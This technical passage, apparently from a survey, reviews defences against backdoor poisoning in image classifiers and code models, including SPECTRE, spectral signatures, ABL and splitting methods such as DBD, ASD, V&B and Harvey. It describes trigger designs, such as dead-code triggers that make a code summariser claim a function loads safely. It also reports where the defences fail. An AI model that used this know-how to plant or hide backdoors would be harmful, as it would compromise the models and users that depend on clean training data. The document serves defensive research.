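The robust estimation algorithm starts with the ordinary covariance and checks whether the samples include more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution with that covariance would produce. If they do, it sets aside the most extreme samples and estimates the covariance again. It repeats this until the excess disappears, then estimates the mean in a similar way. The estimates are provably accurate if the clean data is Gaussian and there are enough samples. Real representations may not be Gaussian, which is one reason the estimate can fail when too many directions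 are kept.

**Whitening.** With the estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, each compressed representation $h_i$ becomes

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$$

**Scoring.** After whitening, the clean samples have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any excess should come mainly from the poison. This excess may lie in one direction or in many. SPECTRE adapts a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) that covers both cases:

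$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples and $I$ is the identity matrix, the covariance that clean samples should have. The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions with more excess variance, and $\alpha$ controls how much more. When $\alpha$ is zero, every direction counts equally, so the score depends only on a sample's distance from the centre. When $\alpha$ is infinite, only the top direction counts, as in spectral signatures.

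Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4 throughout. In a test with 500 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of the poisoned images, while scoring with $\alpha = 4$ missed none. In a second test, with 62 poisoned images divided among three trigger pixels, scoring by distance missed 22 and scoring with $\alpha = 4$ missed 5.

SPECTRE then removes the samples with the highest scores, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, and the defender retrains.

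The method also needs a value for $k$. No fixed value worked for every attack. In the worst cases, $k = 20$ removed none of the poison and $k = 100$ removed 4%. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it runs the filter, whitens the whole class using the covariance of the samples that remain, and computes the average score. A high average suggests that the removed samples lay far from the others, so SPECTRE chooses the $k$ with the highest average. Choosing $k$ this way removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case.

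The same comparison across classes identifies the likely target class, and it was correct for every attack with an ASR above 33%. SPECTRE can therefore filter only that class, which greatly reduces the loss of clean data. Qi and colleagues found that on the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set, SPECTRE discarded 1.5% of the images, spectral signatures discarded 15%, and activation clustering discarded none.

The next table shows how many poisoned images each method removed in Hayase and colleagues' experiments. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image has one of three marks, but the attacker puts all three on the same image when attacking the trained model.

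| Attack | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| one pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| faint stripes, wrong label | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| faint stripes, wrong label | 125 | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| clean-label, altered with a generative model | 125 | 28 | 20 | 125 |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the attack success rate was 0.4% or less for the pixel and stripe attacks in the table. Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate test with 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the filter removed none of them without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it whitened with the robust estimate.

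Qi and colleagues obtained similar results on CIFAR-10 with six other attacks, each using 150 poisoned images. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison for every attack. Spectral signatures removed 98% for BadNets but only 54% for Blend. Activation clustering found all the BadNets poison but no more than a third of the poison from any other attack. These figures somewhat overstate the defences' performance, because the researchers trained networks with and without data augmentation (random flipping and cropping of training images) for each defence and reported the better result.

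SPECTRE also fails in some cases, as Hayase and colleagues found when they tested it on nine other pairs of source and target classes. With one pixel and 125 poisoned images, it removed at least 118 of them in every case. With three pixels, it removed 122 from one class but none from two others. When the poisoned images were dogs labelled "cat", it removed only one, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer that SPECTRE examines.

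Filtering only one class is also risky. In Qi and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from the Dynamic, TaCT or Blend attacks, probably because it filtered the wrong class. Spectral signatures, which filters every class, removed between 71% and 98%. Filtering every class therefore gives some protection against this mistake, though it discards more clean data. Neither method is reliable against attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress the signature.

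SPECTRE still needs a guess at the poisoning rate, both to compute its robust estimate and to decide how many samples to remove. Hayase and colleagues gave every method the true number of poisoned images. When they varied how many samples SPECTRE removed, the result changed little as long as it removed at least as many as were poisoned, so a defender who guesses too low doesn't have the same margin for error.

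### The same settings on code models

Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that process code, and many copied their settings from earlier work. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how well those settings work in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. Their models learned to write short descriptions of Python functions. Each poisoned function contained a trigger that did not affect what the code did, and all the poisoned functions had the same one-sentence description, which said that the function loaded safely from disk.

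The attacks used three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is always the same code, such as one line of dead code, which has no effect when the program runs. A grammatical trigger varies the dead code from one function to the next. An adaptive trigger, the kind used in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), depends on the surrounding code. Each kind was tested at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and all nine attacks had an ASR of 100% without a defence.

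For code, the usual settings are to use ten singular vectors and remove a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues compared these with other combinations, using between 1 and 50 vectors, removing 10% or 15% of the data, and taking the representations from either of two code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. They count the usual settings as suboptimal for six of the nine attacks, although the attack success rate (ASR) differed between the usual and best settings in only five. Against the grammatical trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, the usual settings left the ASR at 100%, while the best combination reduced it to 4%. Against the fixed trigger at the same rate, the ASR was 98% with the usual settings and 28% with the best combination. At a 10% poisoning rate, even the best combination left the ASR for the grammatical trigger at 99%.

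The number of vectors mattered most when poison was rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, settings with ten or more vectors left an average ASR of 11%, compared with 98% for settings with one to three. This fits results on images, where a weak signature tends to lie below the top direction. Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer vectors work better at higher rates, but their evidence is weak. The averages were 76% and 82% at a 5% rate, and 90% and 92% at a 10% rate, with wide, overlapping margins of error.

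Removing 15% of the data worked better on average than removing 10%, with an attack success rate of 67% instead of 78%. Representations from CodeBERT worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, while those from CodeT5 worked better against adaptive ones.

A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. Increasing the number of vectors from 10 to 50 halved the ASR for the adaptive trigger, from 25% to 12.5%, and for the grammatical one, from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still succeeded every time. The round percentages suggest that Le and colleagues had few triggered test samples, so the size of these improvements is uncertain.

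Le and colleagues found the best combinations by retraining a model for each one and measuring its ASR. A defender couldn't do this, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Le and colleagues also looked for a measure that could predict the defence's success with less retraining. The share of poison removed was a weak predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement). The share of the remaining data that was clean did better, at 0.76. The second measure can save researchers a lot of retraining, but computing it still requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

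Le and colleagues suggest that defenders estimate the poisoning rate from the model's test score. If the test data comes from the same poisoned source, a backdoored model will score unusually well because it has learned the attacker's stock sentence. With 10% poison, the score rose from the clean model's 17.7 to about 26. With 1%, it was between 17.4 and 19.5, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. They advise a defender who sees no clear jump to assume a low poisoning rate and use many vectors. But a clean dataset would show no jump either, so a defender following this advice would discard a tenth or more of it.

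## Isolating and unlearning during training: anti-backdoor learning

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues published in 2021, can work after finding only a tenth of the poisoned samples, whereas spectral signatures and SPECTRE have to find nearly all of them. ABL isolates a small set of samples that are very likely to be poisoned, then uses that set to train the backdoor out of the network, even though the rest of the poison is still in the dataset.

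### Fast learning and a single target

ABL relies on two observations. The first is that the loss on poisoned samples drops early in training. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on nine copies of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack. In every case, the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were SIG and two attacks that work on the network's internal features, FC and LBA. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned images also fell faster when more of the images were poisoned.

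Li and colleagues explain that deleting the images with the lowest loss after about five epochs fails as a defense. Poisoned images have a low loss on average by then, but some still have a high loss, and attacks such as Dynamic can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help, because many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs.

The second observation is that poisoned images usually all have the same label. They also share a trigger, so the network learns a single link between that trigger and that label. Weakening the link on some of the poisoned images should weaken it on the others, including any the defender never found.

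### Holding the clean samples back

For the first stage of training, ABL replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with a loss that Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole dataset and γ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. If an image's loss is above γ, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. If it is below γ, the sign is negative and training raises the loss. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%, so the rule stops the network from becoming much more confident than that about a clean image.

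The rule applies to poisoned images too, since the defender doesn't know which they are. Li and colleagues say that the rule fails to hold these images at the threshold because their loss drops so quickly. The loss function helps explain why the rule doesn't immediately raise their loss back to the threshold. When the network gives a label the probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, and the strength of its push on the label's score is $1-p$. An image whose loss is just under 0.5 therefore gets a push of about 0.39 toward higher loss, while one whose loss is 0.01 gets a push of only 0.01.

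To illustrate the difference with a toy calculation, suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives a label with score $s$ the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. One clean and one poisoned image both start with a score of 0. Each update raises the score by $1-p$ times a step size, which is 0.5 for the clean image and 10 for the poisoned one. The larger step represents the advantage of a shared trigger. As *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* explains, updates from poisoned images add up because the images contain the same pattern, while those from varied clean images partly cancel out.

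| | Loss on the clean image | Next push | Loss on the poisoned image | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.69 | down | 0.69 | down |
| after update 1 | 0.58 | down | 0.0067 | up |
| after update 2 | 0.49 | up | 0.0072 | up |
| after update 3 | 0.56 | down | 0.0077 | up |
| after update 4 | 0.48 | up | 0.0083 | up |

The clean image's loss hovers around the threshold of 0.5. The poisoned image's loss falls far below 0.5 in a single update, then takes 17 more updates to climb back above it. The next update drops it to 0.01 again. The poisoned image almost always has the lower loss, so a defender could find it by sorting the two images by loss. In a real network, the images affect one another and their losses change less regularly, but sorting works similarly.

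Li and colleagues tested local gradient ascent against BadNets with 10% of the data poisoned, by isolating the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. With ordinary training, 26% of the isolated images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned, compared with 21% in a 12-class subset of ImageNet and 89% in GTSRB. With local gradient ascent, all the isolated images were poisoned in all three datasets, whether the loss threshold γ was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. A higher threshold widened the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images, but training became less steady at 1.5.

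Li and colleagues also tried choosing the images with activation clustering and spectral signatures, which were precise against BadNets and Trojan (an attack whose patch the attacker derives from a trained network) but poor against Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. They had more success with the flooding loss, $|\ell - b| + b$, which other researchers had designed to prevent overfitting. Like local gradient ascent, it reverses the direction of training when the loss falls below a threshold, $b$, and it gave nearly the same protection. BackdoorBench's implementation of ABL offers both.

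### Raising the loss on the isolated samples

For unlearning, ABL uses a second loss, called global gradient ascent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{\mathcal{D}}_c}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{\mathcal{D}}_b}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

$\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ is the isolated set, and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$ is everything else. The first term is ordinary training. The minus sign reverses training on the isolated images, so the network becomes less likely to give them the attacker's chosen label. Unlike the local version, this loss has no threshold at which training changes direction.

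In the paper's main formula, training switches directly from the first loss to the second after 20 of 100 epochs. The procedure that Li and colleagues describe in their appendix has another stage in between:

| Epochs | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | all the data, with local gradient ascent and γ = 0.5 | to separate the losses |
| end of epoch 20 | the 1% of samples with the lowest loss are set aside | to obtain the isolated set |
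| 21–80 | all the data, with the ordinary loss and data augmentation | to recover accuracy |
| 81–100 | global gradient ascent on the isolated set, at a learning rate of 0.0001 | to unlearn the backdoor |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network's weights. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.1 in the first stage, a thousand times higher than during unlearning.

The 60 ordinary epochs are necessary because the first stage deliberately stops the network from learning the clean images well. But those epochs include all the poisoned data, so the network also has plenty of time to learn the backdoor. ABL lets the backdoor form and removes it at the end, although it is often described as preventing backdoors. A run stopped after epoch 80 will therefore probably produce a backdoored model, even if its accuracy looks good.

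ABL adds little to training time. The isolation step took about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a tenth of the roughly 40 minutes that Li and colleagues needed for standard training.

### Why 500 images can be enough

In the main BadNets experiment, ABL isolated 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Deleting the 500 and retraining left the attack success rate at 100%, because the other 4,500 stayed in the data. Unlearning with the same 500 reduced it to 3.04%, with a clean accuracy of 86.11%. So few images can outweigh so many because global gradient ascent averages the loss over the isolated images and the rest of the data separately. Each isolated image therefore has a weight of 1/500, while each of the others has a weight of 1/49,500. Together, the 4,500 remaining poisoned images have a weight of 4,500/49,500, or one eleventh, against a weight of 1 for the isolated set. If the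 network responds to both groups of poisoned images in the same way, which is likely because they share a patch and a label, the push to forget the trigger is eleven times as strong as the push to keep it.

The appendix mentions only the isolated images when it describes the last 20 epochs. If the run left out the first term of the formula, the remaining poison did not affect unlearning.

Li and colleagues also tried ten other ways to remove the backdoor after isolating the same 1%. These included adding noise to the isolated images, shuffling their labels, and discarding them before fine-tuning the network on the rest. All ten left the attack success rate above 99.9%.

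Several of the alternatives did better at an isolation rate of 20% (10,000 images). Retraining on the other 40,000 reduced the attack success rate to 11.21%, and relabelling the isolated images with a network trained on the rest reduced it to 21.26%. Fine-tuning all the layers still left it at 99.12%.

The paper's table for 20% isolation gives ABL's result as 3.04% with an accuracy of 86.11%, the same as in the table for 1%. Two runs would hardly ever match to two decimal places on both measures, and the 10,000 images isolated at 20% must include at least 5,000 clean ones, which should change the outcome. The row was probably carried over from the 1% experiment. The evidence that unlearning beats retraining is therefore strong when a defender has found little of the poison, but the size of its advantage at 20% is unknown.

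In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the isolation rate between 1% and 20% for six attacks. Higher rates reduced the attack success rate further because they put more poisoned images in the unlearning set. They also put more clean images there, which lowered accuracy. Rates below 5% gave a reasonable balance for all six attacks.

### The results of 2021

Li and colleagues tested ABL on three datasets, with 10% of the training data poisoned and the same settings throughout. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over ten attacks fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. The next table shows each attack's success rate after ABL. Dashes mark combinations they didn't test.

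| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Trojan | 3.8% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Blend | 16.2% | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| Dynamic | 18.5% | 6.2% | – |
| SIG | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| CL | 0.0% | – | – |
| FC | 0.1% | – | – |
| LBA | 0.1% | – | – |
| DFST | 5.3% | – | – |
| CBA | 29.8% | – | – |

ABL was least effective against Blend, Dynamic and CBA, which builds its trigger by mixing features of ordinary images. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a finished model with a small amount of clean data, left a much higher average attack success rate than ABL on CIFAR-10, at 20.40%, but it reduced Blend's success rate to 4.56%.

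Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are hard to isolate and unlearn because their triggers mix with the background and can resemble patterns in clean images. This may be true of Blend, but it doesn't explain why ABL almost eliminated SIG on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the ABL models averaged 84.76% accuracy, slightly more than the 83.55% of the undefended models. But ABL used data augmentation in its middle stage, while Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without it to avoid weakening the attacks. Augmentation usually improves accuracy, so the comparison doesn't rule out that ABL itself lowers it.

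Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate while still isolating only 500 images. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5% for BadNets, 16% for Trojan, 26% for Dynamic and 27% for Blend. With 70% poisoned, the rate was still 5% for BadNets but rose to 29% for Trojan, 62% for Blend and 69% for Dynamic. This decline in performance is consistent with the unlearning formula, which gives the isolated images eleven times the weight of the remaining poison in the main experiment, about twice the weight at 50% poisoning, and 1.4 times at 70%. They add that nobody should train on a dataset with that much poison.

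The lowest poisoning rate in the paper's tests of ABL was 1% of the dataset. At that level, the attack success rate after ABL was 13% for Dynamic, 9% for Blend and about 3% or less for the other four attacks. Several attacks need much less poisoned data than this to work.

The timing of the switch made little difference. When Li and colleagues isolated the images after 10, 30 or 40 epochs instead of 20, the attack success rate for BadNets stayed between 1% and 4%. They also considered γ easy to choose, but they based this on how precisely ABL isolated images poisoned by BadNets, one of the easiest attacks. Zhao and Wressnegger later retested ABL for *Two Sides of the Same Coin* and found that the best γ depended on the attack. They picked the best of six values for each attack, which a defender without the trigger can't do.

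### When the isolated samples are clean

ABL isolates the same share of the dataset whether or not it is poisoned. If CIFAR-10 contains 250 poisoned images, at least 250 of the 500 isolated images are clean, and if it contains none, all 500 are clean. The isolated clean images are those the network learned most easily, such as typical airplanes against a blue sky. Raising the loss on them can damage the network's performance on similar images, just as unlearning a few triggered images affects all other triggered images.

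Estimates of how much ABL reduces accuracy on unpoisoned data vary widely. Li and colleagues report 88.41% accuracy for ABL on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, against 89.12% for ordinary training. They suggest that ABL could be useful on clean data, because it stops a network from overfitting to very easy samples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports a much larger drop, from 91.19% without a defence to 70.35% with ABL. On unpoisoned GTSRB, accuracy fell from 99.33% to 83.90%. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured 91.26% for ABL on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where three other training-stage defences reached about 93%. On Tiny-ImageNet, ABL reached 39.59%, while one of the other defences reached 56.35%.

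Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate used for unlearning. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) describes the rate in ABL's official code as too high because it caused a large loss of accuracy on clean data. The researchers lowered it to 0.0001, the value Li and colleagues give in their appendix. Anyone who runs the code without checking this setting may get a much less accurate model than Li and colleagues report.

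The decoy-shortcut comparison also appears to mix results from different runs. Its figures for ABL against BadNets, a 3.04% attack success rate and 86.11% accuracy, match those in the 2021 paper and were probably copied from it. The 70.35% accuracy on clean data must come from a different run, since the 2021 paper gives 88.41%. The table therefore doesn't show that ABL is 16 points more accurate when trained on poisoned data than on clean data.

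One way to limit the harm is to isolate fewer clean samples. Iwahana and colleagues mention a successor, PIPD, that aims to do this by refining the isolated set in several rounds. A defender can also replace the isolation stage and keep the unlearning. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* does this with two other detectors, using each to select 1% of the training samples.

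*UPGP* changes the unlearning step itself. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss on poisoned samples and $g_c$ the gradient on clean ones. A small step of size η that raises the poisoned loss changes the clean loss by roughly

$$\Delta \ell_c \approx \eta\, g_c \cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and unlearning hardly affects the clean task. If they aren't, the defender can remove the part of the step that points along the clean gradient. With a single clean gradient, the corrected step would be

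$$g_b' = g_b - \frac{g_b \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c$$

UPGP applies the same idea to the gradients of many normal samples. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the method requires knowing which samples are normal. If some poisoned samples are mistaken for normal ones, the correction would protect part of the backdoor along with the clean task.

### When gradient ascent goes too far

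In ordinary training, the gradient on a label's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that label, so it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. During gradient ascent, it instead grows toward its maximum of 1 as the network gives the attacker's label a lower probability, and the loss has no upper limit at which ascent would stop. Too many or overly large updates can therefore damage the network well beyond the backdoor, which is a good reason for ABL's low learning rate and short unlearning stage.

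The loss also doesn't specify which class the network should output instead. A network that no longer classifies a patched frog as an airplane might equally classify it as a frog or a ship. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports that plain gradient ascent can redirect a trigger to other classes instead of removing it. Its proposed remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, adds a penalty that adjusts during unlearning to keep the ascent from becoming too strong.

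The attack success rate doesn't detect this failure because it counts only images the model assigns to the original target class. If the model labeled every patched frog a ship, the rate would be zero even though the patch still controlled the model. A researcher who has the trigger can check by measuring how often the model gives triggered images their true labels. Li and colleagues report only the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images, so their results don't show whether some triggers shifted to a different class.

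### Combining isolation with adversarial training

The early gap in loss that ABL relies on may not always appear. Zhao and Wressnegger trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poison. The gap was clear when 10% of the images were poisoned but disappeared at 1%. Li and colleagues had still seen a gap at 1% with their smaller network, and ABL had reduced the attack success rate to 3.01%. The two groups also used different training settings, so a defender can't assume that a gap observed with one network will appear with another.

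Zhao and Wressnegger's alternative, A-ABL, separates samples by how easily a tiny change to the image can fool the network. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The method has three stages:

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs in the ordinary way.
2. Try to fool it on every training image by changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels. Discard the images that resist, using an automatic threshold to separate them from the others.
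3. Train a new network on the rest with adversarial training, which computes harmful changes of up to 8 brightness levels during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly.

The second stage catches visible patches, because the network has learned them so strongly that small changes elsewhere don't alter its answer. It misses faint triggers such as those of Blend and WaNet, which small changes easily disrupt. But this fragility also prevents the network from relying on them during adversarial training. Neither step is enough on its own, as the CIFAR-10 results show:

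| Attack | Poison in the remaining data | ASR: filtering only | ASR: adversarial training only | ASR: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Dynamic | 0.32% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blend | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

For the Dynamic attack, about 130 images, or 0.32% of the remaining data, were enough to plant the backdoor when the last stage used ordinary training.

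Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 3.00% for A-ABL and 11.23% for ABL. Most of the difference comes from WaNet, which still succeeded 56% of the time after ABL. Without WaNet, ABL's average would be 3.8%. On GTSRB, A-ABL's advantage came from more of the attacks. Blend, WaNet and ISSBA each still succeeded at least 98% of the time after ABL, and the average success rate was 44% for ABL and 1.3% for A-ABL.

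This protection lowers A-ABL's accuracy. It averaged 82.90% on the poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, compared with 88.49% for ABL, and reached only 83.77% when the data was clean. Adversarial training is also slow because it takes ten extra steps on each batch to find the harmful changes, but the resulting network classifies about 47% of test images correctly when an attacker alters them by up to 8 brightness levels. Adversarial training on the unfiltered data reached 83.42% accuracy, so a defender who already planned to use it would lose about half a percentage point by adding the filter.

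## Later training procedures that split the dataset

Like ABL and A-ABL, most later training-stage defences divide the data into trusted and suspect parts. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, compare such defences by how they first divide the data, how they revise the division during training, and what they do with each part. ABL divides the data quickly by loss, never revises the division, and unlearns the suspect part. Gao and colleagues object that ABL can't correct an early mistake in the division, and that unlearning can reduce accuracy.

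The table sorts ABL and its successors by these choices.

| Defence | First division | Revision | Use of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | the 1% of samples with the lowest loss are suspect | none | unlearn the suspects |
| DBD | the half with the lowest loss is trusted, after a stage that ignores labels | during the last stage | train on trusted samples with labels and on suspects without them |
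| ASD | ten known clean images per class are trusted | the trusted part grows throughout | the same as DBD |
| CBD | none; each sample gets a weight | weights change during training | train on everything, by weight |
| V&B | samples with confident predictions are suspect | every few epochs | train on blended trusted images, then relabel the suspects |
| Harvey | the half with the lowest loss is suspect | over repeated rounds | train on the trusted part, discard the rest |
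| ABCS | samples with uncertain predictions are trusted | scores build up over 40 epochs | train on the trusted part, discard the rest |

DBD and ASD mostly treat samples with a low loss as clean, while V&B, Harvey and ABCS treat samples that a network is slow to learn as clean. Both rules can work because the networks are trained differently. A patched frog labelled "airplane" has a high loss if the network has learned to recognise frogs but not the trigger, and a low loss if it has learned the trigger.

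### Learning the clean task first

DBD, short for decoupling-based backdoor defence, comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They found that poisoned samples cluster together in a network's latent representations mostly because the network learns from images and labels at the same time. DBD separates the two:

1. Remove all the labels and train the network's main layers by self-supervised learning. The network learns to give two altered versions of the same photo similar representations. The alterations also damage the trigger.
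2. Freeze those layers and train only the final ones, using all the labels. The half of the dataset with the lowest loss becomes the trusted part.
3. Remove the labels from the other half and train the whole network by semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled images with the network's own guesses about unlabelled ones.

After the first stage, a patched frog lies close to other frogs, so the label "airplane" gives it a high loss in the second stage. This reasoning doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, because a patched airplane lies close to other airplanes and has the right label, so it can easily enter the trusted half.

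The second stage also exposes the final layers to all the poison. Gao and colleagues blame this for DBD's occasional failures, such as a 100% ASR for the Dynamic attack on CIFAR-10. The method does worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of that dataset with each of five dirty-label attacks, between 19% and 20% of the half that DBD trusted was poisoned, so that half contained nearly all the poison. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning clean features on the larger dataset.

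ASD, the method of Gao and colleagues, replaces DBD's long first stage with a clean reference set of ten images per class. These images form the initial trusted pool, and all the training data goes into the suspect pool without its labels. During the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, ASD gradually adds the images with the lowest loss in each class to the trusted pool. It then selects the images with the lowest loss regardless of class, because a quota for the target class could force it to accept poisoned images.

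By epoch 90, most clean images have a loss near zero, but some difficult ones still have a loss as high as that of the poisoned images. ASD separates these difficult images from the poisoned ones by training a temporary copy of the network on the whole poisoned dataset for one epoch. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly because the trigger is easy to learn. ASD then adds the images whose loss fell least to the trusted pool and discards the copy. In a test with 20% poison, leaving out this separation step reduced accuracy to about 80%.

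In the ASD paper's main CIFAR-10 tests, the average ASR over six attacks was 1.1%, and accuracy was 93.3%. ASD took 9,990 seconds, compared with 3,200 for ABL and 45,850 for DBD.

The reference images don't all have to be clean, but only a few can be poisoned. With three poisoned images among the 100, the ASR was at most 4.1% for each of four attacks. With four, it rose to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for CL. A defender with no clean images from the original source may be able to use images from another dataset. When Gao and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photos to start ASD on CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 2.4% and 3.5%, and accuracy was 92% to 93%.

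### Learning the backdoor first

Other defences deliberately train a backdoored network and use it to protect a second one. Abbasi and colleagues explain that causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD) treats the trigger as a confounder, an outside factor that creates a misleading association between images and labels. In the version *Mendata* (2023) describes, CBD trains the first network on the poisoned data for five epochs, so that it learns mainly the backdoor. It then trains the second network for 100 epochs, reweighting the samples so that its latent representations are independent of the first's.

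If the first stage is too short, the first network may not learn the trigger, but if it is too long, the network also learns useful features, which the second network would then have to avoid. The original code chooses the best of three, five and eight epochs, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell which removes the backdoor best.

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces V&B, which trains two networks, a backdoored "Victim" and a "Beneficiary" that the defender keeps. The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one epoch, then only on images it classifies confidently. Many of these are poisoned, so it increasingly specialises in the trigger. The Beneficiary trains on the other images.

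The division misses some poison, so V&B adds two safeguards. AttentionMix finds the part of an image to which a network responds most strongly, often the trigger in a poisoned image, and blends it with the same part of another image. Then, when the Beneficiary relabels the suspect images, V&B subtracts the Victim's predicted probabilities from each new label and sets any negative values to zero. If the Beneficiary still labels a patched frog "airplane" and the Victim gives "airplane" a probability of 0.98, only 0.02 of the bad label remains. If the Victim gives "frog" a probability of 0.05 for a clean frog, 0.95 of the correct label remains.

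Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives the ASR after each addition.

| Parts in use | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 100% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| division only | 10.0% | 76.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| plus AttentionMix | 0.4% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% |
| plus relabelled suspects | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 28.8% |
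| plus subtraction for suspects | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| plus subtraction for trusted images | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Splitting the dataset alone hardly weakened the WaNet or Dynamic attacks. Most of V&B's protection against them came from limiting the effect of the poisoned samples it had missed.

Harvey tries to make the division itself accurate. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a network can learn the backdoor more easily than the clean task, so a strongly backdoored network should be a better guide to the poison than a clean one. Harvey has four stages:

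1. Train a network on everything for 20 epochs, and mark the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. Start a new reference network. In each round, train it on suspect images for ten epochs, spend one epoch raising its loss on the presumed clean images that it classifies correctly, and divide the dataset again. The half of the suspects with the lowest loss becomes the training set for the next round.
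3. Divide the final suspects once more, using the reference network from the first round. By the last round, the reference network is so biased towards the backdoor that most clean images of the target class look suspect as well. The earlier network can still separate many of them from the poison.
4. Train a new network on all the images judged clean.

To divide the data, Harvey uses a loss called reverse cross-entropy:

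$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = C\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reference network assigns to the image's label, and $C$ is a constant. With a threshold of $C/2$, an image is suspect if $p$ is above 50%. Ordinary loss, $-\ln p$, would rank the images in the same order, so the advantage of reverse cross-entropy is its convenient threshold. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried ordinary loss with a threshold of 5, an image counted as clean only if $p$ was below 0.7%. This excluded too many clean images, and accuracy under WaNet fell from 93.6% to 84.1%.

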